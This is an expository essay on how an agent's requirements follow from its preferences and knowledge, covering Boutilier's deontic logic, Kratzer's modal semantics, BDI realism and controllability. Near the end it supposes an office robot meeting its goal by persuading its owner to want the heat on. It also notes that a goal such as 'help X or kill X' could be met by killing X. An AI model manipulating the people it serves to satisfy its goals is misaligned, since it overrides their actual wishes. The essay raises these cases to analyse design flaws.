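# What an AI agent is required to do when it pursues goals under uncertainty

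## How a requirement is derived from a goal

A planning-based account is any theory that works out what an agent must do to reach a goal from its goals or preferences, its information and the plans open to it. The simplest such account includes facts the agent already knows among its requirements. For example, someone who wants to arrive at work dry and knows that it is raining should take an umbrella, but this account implies that they must also see to it that it rains, which hardly anyone would accept.

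The question of how to derive a requirement from a goal falls between deontic logic and automated planning. Deontic logic studies what follows from statements about what is permitted, forbidden or obligatory, and related notions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Deontic Logic*, 2006). Automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, computes sequences of actions that lead to a goal. *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation* (Boutilier, 1994) combines the two in a logic that derives the goals an agent should pursue from its user's preferences. Boutilier observes that people may expect an artificial agent to serve a user or designer who has somehow told it what they want. Anyone who relies on such an agent needs a rule that correctly derives what it should do from those wishes and from what it knows.

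### States, actions and plans

*A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) introduces the parts of a planning problem with the example of a father who wants his daughter's birthday present at home and wrapped by the next day. The present is at the post office, unwrapped. A *state* describes everything the problem takes into account, which here includes where the father is, where the present is, and whether it is wrapped. Logicians call a state a *possible world*. A *proposition* is anything that is true or false at each state, so it picks out the set of states where it is true. The goal is a proposition, and the states where it is true are the *goal states*.

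An *action* takes the agent from one state to another and may have preconditions. For example, the father can wrap the present only once he has it. In the simplest case, a *plan* is a sequence of actions, and it solves the problem if it leads from the initial state to a goal state. The father's plan is to walk to the post office, pick up the present, walk home and wrap it. Every plan that works includes wrapping the present, so this is arguably something he must do.

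Bolander then supposes that the town has two post offices and the father does not know which one has the parcel. His information now leaves two states open. The set of states that an agent's information leaves open is its *belief state*, and a proposition that is true in every one of those states is a *known fact*. The father knows that he is at home and that the parcel is at one of the two post offices, because both propositions are true in both states. He does not know that the parcel is at the first office, because it is elsewhere in one of the states.

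The father could plan to try both offices regardless, but a better plan is to try the first, go home if the parcel is there, and otherwise go on to the second. While planning, he cannot tell whether he will get the parcel at the first office, but he will know once he has tried. Bolander distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from the kind that persists while the agent acts, and a planner that ignores the difference will miss plans that branch on what the agent finds out.

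In *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions*, Brafman and Shani (2014) define a branching plan as a tree in which each node carries an action and each edge leaving the node carries one possible observation. The agent follows the edge that matches what it observes. An observation shrinks the belief state because the agent can discard every state in which it would have observed something else. The tree is a solution only if it reaches the goal from every state the agent initially considers possible. Because these trees can grow exponentially with the number of propositions, Brafman and Shani's planner instead makes a provisional plan and replans when an observation contradicts its assumptions.

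A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or to each history of observations, that the agent may encounter. A branching plan is a policy for the histories that can arise while the agent follows it.

### Why Boutilier starts from preferences

In the usual approach to planning, an agent receives a set of goal states and looks for a way to reach one of them. Boutilier objects that such an agent has no guidance when the goal is out of reach. He imagines an agent told to have parts A and B at a certain location by 5 p.m. If it cannot find B, no plan leads to a goal state, and the goal alone gives it no reason to deliver only A rather than do nothing.

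Closeness to the goal is a poor basis for giving the agent credit, as Boutilier points out in *A Modal Characterization of Defeasible Deontic Conditionals and Conditional Goals*. Missing a deadline by a small margin can be worse than ignoring the task, and an agent that cannot achieve one half of a two-part goal sometimes should not attempt the other half. The right action depends on what the user wants in the new circumstances. The user might accept substitute parts C and D, or might prefer to delay the delivery until next week.

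Goals also have exceptions, and the exceptions have exceptions. A supplier wants parts to reach customers within 24 hours unless the customer's account is past due, but an important enough customer gets the parts even then. To state this as a single fixed goal, someone would have to foresee every such case and write it in.

Boutilier takes preferences as basic and derives goals from them. A *preference ordering* ranks all possible worlds from best to worst. Ties can occur, but any two worlds are comparable, and if one world is at least as good as a second and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. The ranking may express a user's tastes, a moral code or a legal code, and the logic is the same in each case. The worlds at the top correspond to the goal states of the older picture. The ranking also has lower levels, which the older picture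 lacked, and these determine what the agent should strive for when it cannot reach the top worlds.

The ordering ranks possible worlds without assigning them numbers. Standard decision theory would have the agent maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, but Boutilier doubts that users can always supply the figures. A full calibration takes at least as many questions as there are possible worlds. That number doubles with each further yes-or-no fact, so five facts give 32 worlds and twenty give more than a million. A ranking avoids this calibration, but it does not show how much better one world is than another, which the agent would need to know to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely disaster.

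### The best-outcomes rule

The basic notion in Boutilier's logic is conditional preference. He writes I(B|A), "ideally B given A", for the claim that B holds in all the best A-worlds, where an A-world is a world in which A is true. Let best(A) stand for the set of most preferred A-worlds, and ‖B‖ for the set of all worlds in which B is true. Then:

I(B|A) if and only if best(A) ⊆ ‖B‖

The claim I(B | A) is true if and only if B is true in all the highest-ranked worlds where A is true. If A is true in no world, the claim is trivially true. I(B), which has no condition, means that B is true in all the highest-ranked worlds overall.

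Boutilier's umbrella example shows how these statements interact. Let R stand for rain, U for having an umbrella, and ¬ for "not". A commuter can hold both I(¬U), ideally no umbrella, and I(U|R), ideally an umbrella given rain. These are consistent because the first is about the best of all worlds and the second is about the best worlds where it rains. Together they entail a third preference, I(¬R), ideally no rain. If it rained in one of the best worlds, that world would also be one of the best rainy worlds, so by I(U|R) the commuter would have an umbrella in it. But by I(¬U), the commuter has no umbrella in any of the best worlds.

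Now suppose that the commuter also prefers to have no umbrella when it rains and she drives. By the same reasoning, her stated preferences, taken literally, imply that the best outcomes when it rains are ones in which she walks. She may well not have meant that. Boutilier's explanation is that people often build their expectations into what they say. "I want my umbrella if it's raining" may assume that the speaker usually cannot drive, in which case she means that she wants an umbrella given rain *and no car*.

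Getting from a conditional preference to a requirement takes one more step, which logicians call *detachment*. It would derive "the commuter must have an umbrella" from "if it rains, ideally an umbrella" and the fact that it is raining. Detachment is not valid in Boutilier's logic. I(U|R) and R do not entail I(U), because I(U) is about the best worlds overall, and it does not rain in those. Boutilier does not want detachment to be valid, because a further fact, such as that she is driving, may overturn the conclusion.

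His alternative is to put everything the agent knows behind the bar. Write K for the conjunction of the agent's known facts, so that the K-worlds are the agent's belief state. The best-outcomes rule is then:

The agent is required to make B true if and only if I(B|K), that is, best(K) ⊆ ‖B‖

A proposition is a requirement if it holds in all the best outcomes compatible with K, what the agent knows. Boutilier tentatively adopts this rule in his earlier paper as a "deontic strategy". He also lets K include what the agent expects by default. If the sky is cloudy and clouds normally bring rain, the agent should plan for rain even though it does not strictly know that rain will fall.

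The rule gives the sensible verdict in a puzzle that a plain "it ought to be that" operator cannot represent adequately. Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother. If she buys it, she ought to call to say that she is coming, and if she doesn't, she ought not to call. She doesn't buy it. In the best worlds overall, Arabella buys the ticket and calls. Once K contains the fact that she has not bought a ticket, she makes no call in the best remaining worlds, so the rule requires her not to call. This requirement is consistent with the claim that ideally she would have bought the ticket and called.

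### What ought to be and what an agent ought to do

The commuter prefers dry weather, so by her ranking it ought not to rain, but neither she nor any robot of hers can do anything about it. A ranking can therefore imply that something ought to be the case without implying that any agent ought to bring it about. Boutilier reads his formula I(B|A) in both ways. Strictly, it means that B is true in the best A-situations; as "a first approximation", it means that if A holds, the agent ought to ensure B. Only the strict reading follows from the definition. The other also requires information about what the agent is able to do, which a preference ordering does not contain.

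Horty (1996), in *Agency and obligation*, argues that saying an agent ought to do something differs even from saying it ought to be that the agent does it. He bases what the agent ought to do on a comparison of the actions open to it. Goranko (2020), in *How deontic logic ought to be*, argues that typical deontic inferences combine sentences about propositions, norms and actions, which have different logical properties, and that formal systems mixing them produce absurd conclusions.

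*From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (Pearl, 1993) uses an example to show why it matters whether an agent finds a fact or produces it. Finding the ground wet during a drought gives people evidence about the natural process behind it, perhaps that the drought is ending, but watering the ground gives them no such evidence. How welcome the wet ground is therefore depends on how it became wet. The best-outcomes rule treats the two cases alike because it depends only on whether a proposition holds in the best worlds.

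The word "requirement" can mean either a necessary condition or an instruction to act. The best-outcomes rule yields necessary conditions, so if the rule requires B and B is false, the agent has missed the best outcome. An instruction should offer more than this, since an agent that carries it out expects to have done what was wanted. For example, if the agent helps X in all the best worlds, then in all of those worlds it helps X or kills X, so the rule requires "help X or kill X" as well as "help X". The longer sentence is harmless as a necessary condition, but as an instruction it would let the agent comply by killing X.

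Every logical consequence of a requirement is also a requirement, so an agent under the rule has infinitely many and could never work through them one at a time. It needs a *sufficient condition*, which is a proposition C, compatible with K, such that every K-world in which C is true is one of the best K-worlds. For an agent that sees clouds and expects rain, having an umbrella is sufficient. By making that one proposition true, the agent meets all its requirements at once. According to Boutilier, the purpose of deriving goals is to find a rather small set of actions that will suffice, and the infinite set of desirable propositions is only an intermediate step.

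### The office robot

Boutilier tests these ideas on a robot that has to prepare an office before its owner arrives. The robot can bring coffee, bring tea and turn the thermostat up or down, but it can't affect the weather. It knows that the sky is overcast, that the thermostat is low and that neither coffee nor tea is ready. The robot also expects rain, since it normally rains when the sky is overcast.

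When it rains, the owner wants tea and a high thermostat. Otherwise the owner wants coffee and a low thermostat. The right drink matters more than the right temperature, and a surplus drink does no harm, so a desk with both coffee and tea on it satisfies a wish for either. The owner does not care about clouds or rain in themselves. These assumptions fix the whole ranking:

| Rank | If it rains | If it stays dry |
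|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | tea, thermostat high | coffee, thermostat low |
| 2 | tea, thermostat low | coffee, thermostat high |
| 3 | no tea, thermostat high | no coffee, thermostat low |
| 4 (worst) | no tea, thermostat low | no coffee, thermostat high |

Boutilier simplifies the robot's abilities by assuming that each action changes one thing and leaves everything else as it was. For example, turning up the thermostat does not spill the tea. The robot also chooses only once, though that choice may include several actions, so it does not need a branching plan. If the robot is right about the rain, the office is currently in the bottom row.

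## Why the simplest rule makes every known fact a requirement

Only one possible world fits what the office robot knows and expects, and it is the one the robot is already in. That world counts as the best because there is no other world to compare it with. The best-outcomes rule therefore requires the robot to keep the thermostat low and the desk empty. The robot will have met all its requirements even though the owner will arrive on a rainy morning to the worst outcome in the table.

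The owner's preferences are not to blame. The rule treats every agent this way, whatever the agent wants, and the proof takes three lines.

### The proof

Let A be any known fact. As before, K stands for everything the agent knows and best(K) for the most preferred K-worlds.

1. best(K) ⊆ ‖K‖, because the best K-worlds are K-worlds.
2. ‖K‖ ⊆ ‖A‖, because a known fact is true in every K-world.
3. So best(K) ⊆ ‖A‖, which is the rule's condition for requiring A.

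Preferences come in only at line 1, which is true however the agent ranks the worlds. The robot would have the same requirements if its owner had the opposite tastes. Replacing the ranking with numerical utilities would not help either. It might change which K-worlds are best, but the best worlds would still be K-worlds.

The rule also cannot require "not A" when A is known, which is why the robot does nothing. As long as K is consistent, there is at least one best K-world, and "not A" is false in it because A is true there. Under this rule, an agent that knows the thermostat is low can never be required to turn it up. Both results are theorems of Boutilier's logic. I(A|A) holds for every A, and if A is possible, I(B|A) excludes I(¬B|A).

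### Rain as an ideal goal

Boutilier calls a proposition an *ideal goal* if it is true in all the best worlds compatible with what the agent knows and expects. A version of his umbrella example shows why he looks only at those worlds.

The example's three variables are clouds, rain and an umbrella. Boutilier rules out rain from a clear sky, which leaves six worlds. The best are the dry ones without an umbrella, cloudy or not. Rain with an umbrella ranks second, a dry day with an umbrella third, and rain without an umbrella last. The agent knows only that it is cloudy.

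In the best cloudy world, it stays dry and the agent has no umbrella. If the agent went by its knowledge (K) alone, its ideal goals would include dry weather and leaving the umbrella at home. To avoid this, Boutilier first adds the rain the agent expects from the clouds to K, then consults the ranking. That leaves two worlds, rain with an umbrella and rain without, and having the umbrella becomes an ideal goal, as it should. But "it is cloudy" and "it rains" also become ideal goals, and Boutilier includes both among the goals "that must be made true".

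So an agent whose best worlds are all dry acquires rain as a goal once "it rains" is in K, although its preferences have not changed. The agent need only expect rain, because the proof applies to anything in K, however it got there. If the agent then learns that the day will stay dry, "it does not rain" replaces "it rains" among its goals.

### The meaning of "must"

Linguists ran into the same problem while working out what modal verbs mean. Kratzer (1977), in *What ‘must’ and ‘can’ must and can mean*, argued that what must be so depends on a background, such as a body of law or what someone knows. In her later work, this background has two parts. The *modal base* is the set of worlds under consideration, and the *ordering source* ranks them, for instance by how well they comply with a contract. "It must be that p" is true if p is true in all the top-ranked worlds of the modal base. An if-clause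 narrows the modal base to the worlds where the clause is true.

Kratzer's analysis has the same structure as the best-outcomes rule, but it replaces the K-worlds with the narrowed modal base and the preference ordering with the ordering source. Boutilier's ranking compares every pair of worlds, while Kratzer's may leave some pairs uncompared. The proof works for both because it doesn't require every pair to be compared.

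Zvolenszky (2002), in *Is a Possible-Worlds Semantics of Modality Possible?*, shows that "if p, then it must be that p" is therefore a logical truth in Kratzer's semantics. She imagines that Britney Spears has an advertising contract with Pepsi that forbids her to drink any other cola in public. An ordinary conditional such as "If Britney Spears drinks cola in public, then she must drink Pepsi" is correctly true in this semantics, because among the worlds where she drinks cola in public, the ones that comply best with the contract are those where she drinks Pepsi.

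But the rule also makes "If Britney Spears drinks Coke in public, then she must drink Coke in public" true, although her contract forbids it. The if-clause leaves only worlds where she drinks Coke in public, and all of them breach the contract. The highest-ranked of these worlds breach only the clause about other colas. The sentence is true because she drinks Coke in public in every one of them. "If she drinks Coke in public, then she may drink Coke in public" is also true, because permission needs only one top-ranked world where she does so.

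The problem extends to whatever follows from the if-clause. The semantics implies that if Spears drinks Pepsi at 4 a.m., her contract requires her to be awake then. Zvolenszky points out that the problem also affects desires. If the ordering source ranks worlds by what a person wants, "If I file my taxes, then I must file my taxes" is true on the reading "If I file my taxes, then I want to file them."

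In *A semantic constraint on the logic of modal conditionals*, Zvolenszky traces the problem to two assumptions. The first is that a requirement holds if and only if people fulfil it in all the worlds that count. The second is that a conditional requirement works like an unconditional one whenever its condition is met. For example, "If you eat marshmallows, you must brush your teeth" has the same force for someone eating marshmallows as "You must brush your teeth." Neither assumption depends on a particular ranking or a particular grammar of "if". Linguists have proposed several repairs to the semantics, but the best-outcomes rule includes both assumptions.

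### How beliefs turn into goals

Belief-desire-intention logics describe an agent by what it believes, what it wants and what it has committed itself to doing. In *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) developed such a logic as a specification for artificial agents. The agent believes whatever is true in all its *belief worlds*, and its goals are whatever is true in all its *goal worlds*. Cohen and Levesque require every goal world to be one of the belief worlds, a constraint they call *realism*. This stops the agent from adopting goals it believes are unachievable.

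The simplest rule also turns every belief into a goal. If the agent believes p, then p is true in all its belief worlds. The goal worlds are among those, so p is true in all of them too, which makes p a goal. Under this rule, a patient who believes that her dentist closes at five also has the goal that the dentist close at five.

Realism also leads to the *side-effect problem*. Lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) give the example of a patient who intends to go to the dentist and believes that this involves pain. She need not intend the pain, but under realism it is at least a goal. "If I have a tooth filled, it will hurt" is true in all her belief worlds and hence in all her goal worlds. Since having the tooth filled is her goal, she has it filled in all her goal worlds, and so feels pain in all of them.

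Cohen and Levesque claim that their agents nonetheless need not *intend* every side effect they foresee. In their logic, intending something takes more than having it as a goal. A fully committed agent keeps its goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or cannot achieve it. The patient has pain as a goal only while she believes that fillings hurt, and if she hears of a good anaesthetic, she can drop that goal without giving up the filling. This reply separates intentions from side effects, but pain remains one of her goals for as long as she expects it.

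*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) prevents the pain from becoming a goal. Each world in its model is a tree with one past and a branching future, and the branches represent the agent's options. Removing some of the branches produces a *sub-world*. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) gives the example of Phil, a politician who can stand for the House, stand for the Senate or retire. Phil does not seriously consider retiring, so that branch appears in his belief worlds but not in his goal worlds.

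Their condition of *strong realism* requires every belief world to have a sub-world among the goal worlds. This ensures that the agent believes it can reach its goals if it chooses the right actions. But not every goal world has to come from a belief world, so the patient may also have a goal world in which the filling is painless, even though she believes this is impossible. Because the pain is absent from that world, it is not one of her goals, and neither is the general proposition that fillings hurt.

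Strong realism allows such additional worlds but does not require them. An agent without any still has the pain as a goal, so the modeler must already know which beliefs to keep out of the agent's goals. In their paper on deliberation, Rao and Georgeff add the converse requirement that every goal world is a sub-world of some belief world. They describe the resulting conditions as very strong. These conditions rule out the additional worlds, so whatever the agent believes to be inevitable is again a goal.

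### Why the thermostat matters and the rain does not

The same proof shows that "it rains" and "the thermostat is low" are both requirements, but only the thermostat requirement leads the office robot to act wrongly. The robot cannot affect the weather, so requiring rain does not favour any action over another. Keeping "it rains" in K is even useful, because the robot should make tea rather than coffee when it rains.

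But the robot can turn the thermostat up, and its owner would be better off if it did. On a rainy day, making tea and turning up the heat would together take the office from the bottom row of the table to the top. The rule excludes this result because a world with tea and a high thermostat is not a K-world. Boutilier likewise argues that an agent cannot find out whether changing the things it controls would be better if it considers only situations in which they stay as they are.

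As a result, learning more can make the robot less useful. Suppose it knows everything except the thermostat's current setting. K then allows either setting, a high setting is better when it rains, and the rule requires the robot to set the thermostat high. Once the robot reads the dial and finds it low, the rule requires a low setting instead.

Adding dates to propositions helps only if K contains no forecast of what the robot itself will do. K describes the office now, while the owner cares about how it will be on arrival. With dates, the robot can know that the thermostat is low at eight and still have a requirement that it be high at nine. But if the robot expects that nobody, itself included, will touch the thermostat, then K also contains "the thermostat is low at nine", and the same proof makes that a requirement.

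The rule also cannot ignore everything that is already true. If it is raining and there is tea on the desk, the robot should make sure the tea is still there when the owner arrives. This is a sensible *maintenance requirement*, a requirement to keep something true, and it would disappear if the rule excluded every known fact.

### The case for accepting the result

Some logicians knew of the result and saw no need to avoid it. Zvolenszky quotes Bas van Fraassen, who defends the formula for "B ought to be, given B". He argues that if people have put themselves in a situation where they can no longer attain an ideal, the best they can do will involve not attaining it: "No use crying over spilt milk". Zvolenszky also quotes Fred Feldman, who considered treating facts that a person cannot alter as neither obligatory nor forbidden, but decided that the benefit didn't justify the added complexity.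 He prefers to call such facts "somewhat degenerately, obligatory", and isn't concerned about this because nobody can fail to fulfil such obligations.

The defence is stronger if a requirement is just a necessary condition. "It is required that it rain" then means only that the best rainy worlds are rainy, which is true and is not an instruction.

Keeping known facts on the list also keeps the list closed under logic, so whatever follows from a requirement is itself a requirement. This makes a plan easier to check. Boutilier proves, for the finite models he works with, that an action is sufficient exactly when the action together with K entails every ideal goal. In the umbrella case, having the umbrella passes the test because K already includes the clouds and the rain. If the agent struck "it rains" off its list as a known or expected fact, the list would no longer be closed. "It rains and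 I have an umbrella" is not a known or expected fact, so it would stay on the list even though it entails "it rains".

Frank Jackson took the opposite view. The sentence "It ought to be that there are spies given there are spies" seems false to him, and he counts it against a theory if the theory makes it true. Zvolenszky agrees with him about laws and desires but finds some similar sentences about goals harmless. "To get to Besenyőtelek by motorbike, you have to ride a motorbike" is uninformative but true, because the motorbike is part of the goal. If the goal is only to reach Besenyőtelek, in Hungary, then someone who happens to be on a motorbike does not have to ride one, since a car would do. The best-outcomes rule cannot separate these cases, because once K includes the fact that the traveller is going by motorbike, the rule requires the motorbike whether or not it is part of the goal.

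Feldman's argument works for facts the agent cannot change, such as rain that is already falling. It works less well for rain the agent only expects. If the day stays dry, "it rains" was an unmet requirement that the agent could have done nothing about. The argument fails altogether for the thermostat, because the robot can turn it up.

Reading requirements as necessary conditions does not solve the thermostat case either. A low thermostat is necessary for reaching the best K-world, but that world is in the bottom row of the table. Boutilier's test for sufficient actions does not detect the problem, because K already entails all the robot's ideal goals, so the robot passes the test by doing nothing. The defence therefore justifies the rule as a piece of logic, but an agent that chose its actions by the rule would still leave the office cold.

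### Choosing the ideal worlds without regard to knowledge

In *standard deontic logic*, the proof fails at its first line. A proposition is obligatory in this logic if it is true in all the ideal worlds, and the agent's knowledge does not affect which worlds are ideal. The ideal worlds need not be K-worlds, so an agent can know that it is raining without rain being obligatory.

Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, build a version of this logic for agents that act. The situation calculus is a formal language in which each *situation* is a sequence of actions performed from some starting point. Kalala and colleagues add a relation that links every situation s to its deontic alternatives, which have the role of the ideal worlds. Writing Oblg(φ, s) for "φ is obligatory in s", their definition is:

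Oblg(φ, s) if and only if φ is true in every deontic alternative to s

Earlier work in the same language ranked the alternatives by how ideal they were, but Kalala and colleagues drop the ranking. In their example, an agent that unlocks a door becomes obliged to get it locked again, and locking it creates an obligation to notify the manager. An obligation persists until some action ends it, so the door can be unlocked while it is required to be locked. The best-outcomes rule cannot express this kind of conflict between facts and requirements.

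In this system, some facts still become obligations, but through the agent's own actions rather than its knowledge. When an agent performs an ordinary action, such as walking to a door, the new deontic alternatives are the old ones with the same action added, so the agent has walked to the door in all of them. According to the axioms, anyone who has just walked to a door is at that door, so being there is now obligatory. If the agent walks on to another door, being at that other door becomes obligatory instead. The axioms therefore contradict the informal account by Kalala and colleagues, in which walking to the door introduces no new obligation.

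Kalala and colleagues' system also requires its designer to list which actions create which obligations, instead of deriving obligations from goals. That suits the legal contracts they have in mind, where the parties have already written the duties down, but it does not explain how obligations follow from goals, which a planning-based account is meant to do.

Suppose instead that an agent ranks worlds as Boutilier does and takes its requirements from the best worlds overall, regardless of what it knows. In the commuter's best worlds it is dry and she has no umbrella, so she would be required to leave the umbrella at home even while it rains. The office robot's best worlds include both rainy and dry ones, so it would be required to have tea if it rains and coffee if it does not. It would still need to use what it knows about the weather to work out which drink to make. Boutilier therefore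 insists that an agent should not reject everything it knows. If his robot knows that the sky is overcast, it should not choose its goals as though the sky were clear, even if its owner would prefer a clear sky.

Conditional duties cause further difficulty. Zvolenszky (2005), in *Deontic Discourse*, imagines a wine etiquette under which people must drink wine in general, must not drink it with artichokes, and ought to drink Riesling with smoked salmon. If the artichoke rule is judged by the best worlds overall, it is true only if nobody drinks wine in any of them, and then it contradicts the other two rules. The rules are compatible if each is judged by the best worlds in which its condition holds. But then "If you eat artichokes, then you must eat artichokes" is also true, because people eat artichokes in every world considered.

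Zvolenszky concludes that "must" cannot be analyzed in terms of what happens in the best worlds. She proposes treating laws and requirements as facts in their own right, alongside facts about who eats and drinks what. A linguist can accept this, but it doesn't work for a planning-based account, which would have to take as given the requirements it is supposed to derive. Such an account has to let some known facts constrain the choice of best worlds and set others aside. Boutilier divides them by whether the agent can influence them.

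## Separating what the agent can change from what it cannot

Boutilier repairs the best-outcomes rule with two changes, both of which depend on a definition of control. First, the agent looks for the best worlds compatible with the facts it cannot influence, rather than with everything it knows. Second, a proposition that holds in all those worlds counts as a goal only if the agent can control it.

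### Controllable, influenceable and uninfluenceable propositions

The basic propositions in a model, such as "it rains" or "there is tea", are its *atoms*. Boutilier sorts them into those the agent controls and those it does not. The office robot controls the tea, the coffee and the thermostat, but not the clouds or the rain. For each atom it controls, the agent has one action that makes the atom true and another that makes it false.

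Many propositions mix the two sorts of atom, so Boutilier also defines control for propositions in general. Let u be any assignment of true or false to all the uncontrollable atoms, and let v and w be assignments to all the controllable ones. Then a proposition is:

- *controllable* if, for every u, some v makes it true and some w makes it false
- *influenceable* if there are such a v and w for at least one u
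- *uninfluenceable* if there are none for any u

"The thermostat is high or it rains" is influenceable but not controllable. On a dry day, the robot can make it true or false by turning the thermostat up or down, but on a rainy day it is true whatever the robot does. Boutilier calls dry weather a *context* for this proposition. Any proposition "A or X" is also influenceable but not controllable if the agent controls A but not X. "There is tea and the thermostat is high" is controllable, because the robot can make it true or false in any weather.

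An agent can control a proposition in this sense without knowing how to make it true. "The thermostat is high exactly when it rains" is controllable because, whether or not it rains, one setting makes it true and the other makes it false. But a robot that does not know the weather cannot tell which setting to choose. Boutilier also gives a shortcut for classifying propositions, based on the smallest combinations of atoms that guarantee them. The shortcut wrongly excludes this case because it requires a combination made up entirely of atoms the agent controls, which means one choice that works in any weather. The difference between having a choice for each kind of weather and having one that works in all of them matters only when the agent is unsure about the uncontrollable facts, and Boutilier initially assumes the agent knows them.

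### The repaired rule

Keeping the old rule but removing every goal that the agent cannot control would not be enough. This would take the rain off the robot's list but leave the low thermostat on it.

Boutilier therefore changes the set of worlds that the agent compares. He writes KB, for "knowledge base", for the facts the agent starts from. UI(KB) is the agent's *uninfluenceable belief set*, which contains every uninfluenceable proposition that the agent knows or expects to be true. In other words, it is the uninfluenceable part of K. His new rule is:

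B is a *complete-knowledge goal* if and only if best(UI(KB)) ⊆ ‖B‖ and B is controllable

The name reflects the assumption that UI(KB) settles every uncontrollable atom.

For the office robot, UI(KB) amounts to "it is overcast and it rains". This leaves the tea, the coffee and the thermostat open, so the robot now compares eight worlds instead of one. All the best worlds have tea and a high thermostat, so these are the robot's goals. Only some of the best worlds have coffee.

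Two sets of actions achieve the goals. The robot can make tea and turn up the thermostat, or it can do both and make coffee. Either way, the office reaches the top row of the table. Boutilier would normally pick the smaller set because it takes fewer actions, though he notes that a designer could also attach costs to actions. If the owner wants exactly one drink on the desk, the ranking can include that preference, and then the robot must not make coffee.

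The earlier proof that every known fact is required no longer works. Anything that follows from UI(KB) is still true in all the best worlds, but UI(KB) describes circumstances outside the agent's influence. The agent cannot make such a fact false, so the fact is not controllable and is not required. A known fact that the agent does control can still be required, but only if the ranking favours it. The new rule can also require the opposite of a known fact, which the old rule never could.

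One drawback is that the list of goals is no longer closed under logical consequence, so a statement can follow from a goal without being a goal itself. Boutilier's definition implies this, although he says the list is closed. For example, "there is tea or it rains" follows from "there is tea", but it is not a goal on a rainy day because the robot cannot make it false. This does little harm in practice, because the agent can look directly for a set of actions that is sure to lead to one of the best worlds compatible with UI(KB). The goals are still only necessary conditions, so "help X or kill X" can be among them.

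### How control changes the verdict

Under the old rule, Arabella, who has not bought her train ticket, must not call her grandmother. Under the repaired rule, the answer depends on whether she can still buy one. If she can, the missing ticket is not part of UI(KB), and she must buy the ticket and call. If the last train has gone, the missing ticket is a fixed fact and she must not call. Van Fraassen's remark about spilt milk applies only to the second case. Boutilier thinks obligations in general should not depend on known facts that the agent can change.

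His example is a commuter who has not arranged a lift to work on a rainy day. If she cannot arrange one, she needs an umbrella. If she can, and would rather be driven than walk in the rain, she should arrange the lift, and having an umbrella is no longer a goal.

Suppose a commuter who would rather drive says, "I want my umbrella if it's raining." On Boutilier's account, she means that she prefers an umbrella given the beliefs that rain would lead the agent to form about things it cannot change. If rain usually means that no car is available, those beliefs include "no car". A robot that already knows her preferences about driving can infer from the sentence that she usually cannot drive when it rains.

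### Predicting first, then setting facts aside

A fact the agent can change may still be evidence about something it cannot change. Boutilier shows this with an earlier version of the office example, in which the robot controls only the thermostat and has to guess which setting its owner wants. The owner normally wants it low. A high setting suggests the owner chose it and wants it high. But if the owner stayed at home that morning, the caretaker probably turned it up, and the owner wants it low.

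The robot knows that the thermostat is high and that the owner is at home. It concludes that the owner wants a low setting, so it aims to turn the thermostat down. If it knew only that the thermostat was high, it would conclude that the owner wanted it that way and leave it alone. In that second case, a robot that ignored the thermostat reading from the start would have only the general rule to go on, and would turn the heat down against the owner's likely wishes.

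Boutilier's agent therefore first uses everything it knows to predict the facts it cannot control, then sets aside what it can change, and only then looks for the best worlds.

The order is safe only if the rules used for prediction describe evidence and not effects. Changing the thermostat does not change the weather or the owner's wishes, and Boutilier points out that his scheme has to treat all such rules this way. But suppose the owner cares about the temperature of the room, and the robot has the rule "if the thermostat is low, the room will be cold". Because the robot does not set the temperature directly, "the room will be cold" counts as uninfluenceable. The robot predicts it from the low setting, puts it into UI(KB), and treats it as fixed, like the rain. It then has no reason to turn the thermostat up, so it repeats the original error.

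To avoid this, the agent needs a model of what its actions cause, an extension Boutilier suggests. The model would have to distinguish finding that something is true from making it true, as Pearl distinguishes finding the ground wet from wetting it.

### What happens to a known fact

Suppose that there is already tea on the desk when the robot starts work. The facts it knows or expects now play different parts:

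| Fact | Can the robot change it? | Is it true in the best worlds? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | No | Yes, in all | A condition that the robot plans around |
| There is tea | Yes | Yes, in all | A requirement to keep the tea there |
| The thermostat is low | Yes | No, in none | A requirement to turn it up |
| There is no coffee | Yes | In some | No requirement |

The old rule put all four facts on the list of requirements. Now only the tea stays on it, as a maintenance requirement.

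The repaired rule requires tea in both cases, and the robot has to check the desk to find out whether that means making tea or keeping the tea already there. In Boutilier's model, keeping something true requires no action because nothing changes unless the agent changes it. In a real office, where a colleague might drink the tea, the same requirement could mean standing guard or making a second cup.

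### How an agent finds out what it controls

The scheme takes the list of controllable atoms as given, but an agent often discovers what it can do only by planning. The robot may not know whether it can provide tea until it has looked for a way to get water, a kettle and tea leaves. Boutilier recognises that this is circular, since the agent needs a goal before it can plan but can't settle on a goal until it knows what it can achieve.

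His solution is to let the agent start with a rough idea of its abilities. If the agent counts tea as controllable, it believes that it can usually find a plan for tea, perhaps in a library of old plans, and that this plan will not interfere with its other plans. The agent derives its goals on that basis and passes them to a planner. If the planner finds that two of the goals cannot be achieved together, for example because the kettle and the heater would blow the same fuse, it reports the failure, and the agent derives new goals that exclude that combination.

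This loop corrects the agent only when it overestimates its control, because the planner then fails and the agent learns from the failure. If the agent underestimates its control, it will treat a changeable fact as fixed and never use the planner to try to change it. For example, a robot that wrongly believes the thermostat is locked will leave the office cold for as long as it believes this, and no failed plan will reveal the mistake.

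Listing too much as controllable can be dangerous even when the planner succeeds. In the version where the robot has to guess its owner's wishes, the best worlds are those where the thermostat setting matches the wish. The wish is uncontrollable there, so the robot can only adjust the thermostat. If the robot could influence what the owner wants, it could meet its goal just as well by leaving the heat on and persuading the owner to like it. Both outcomes would rank equally, so a designer who objects has to rank them differently or forbid the robot to influence the wish.

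Side effects cause another problem. Boutilier imagines an agent that has to paint a blemished part and must first move some equipment to one of three places. Nobody has said where the equipment should go, so the agent cannot show from the stated preferences that any of the three moves is acceptable, and it cannot decide what to do. Boutilier solves this with Pearl's System Z, which ranks every world as high as the stated preferences allow. The agent then treats all three places as equally good and can paint the part, but it also treats any side effect that nobody has mentioned as harmless.

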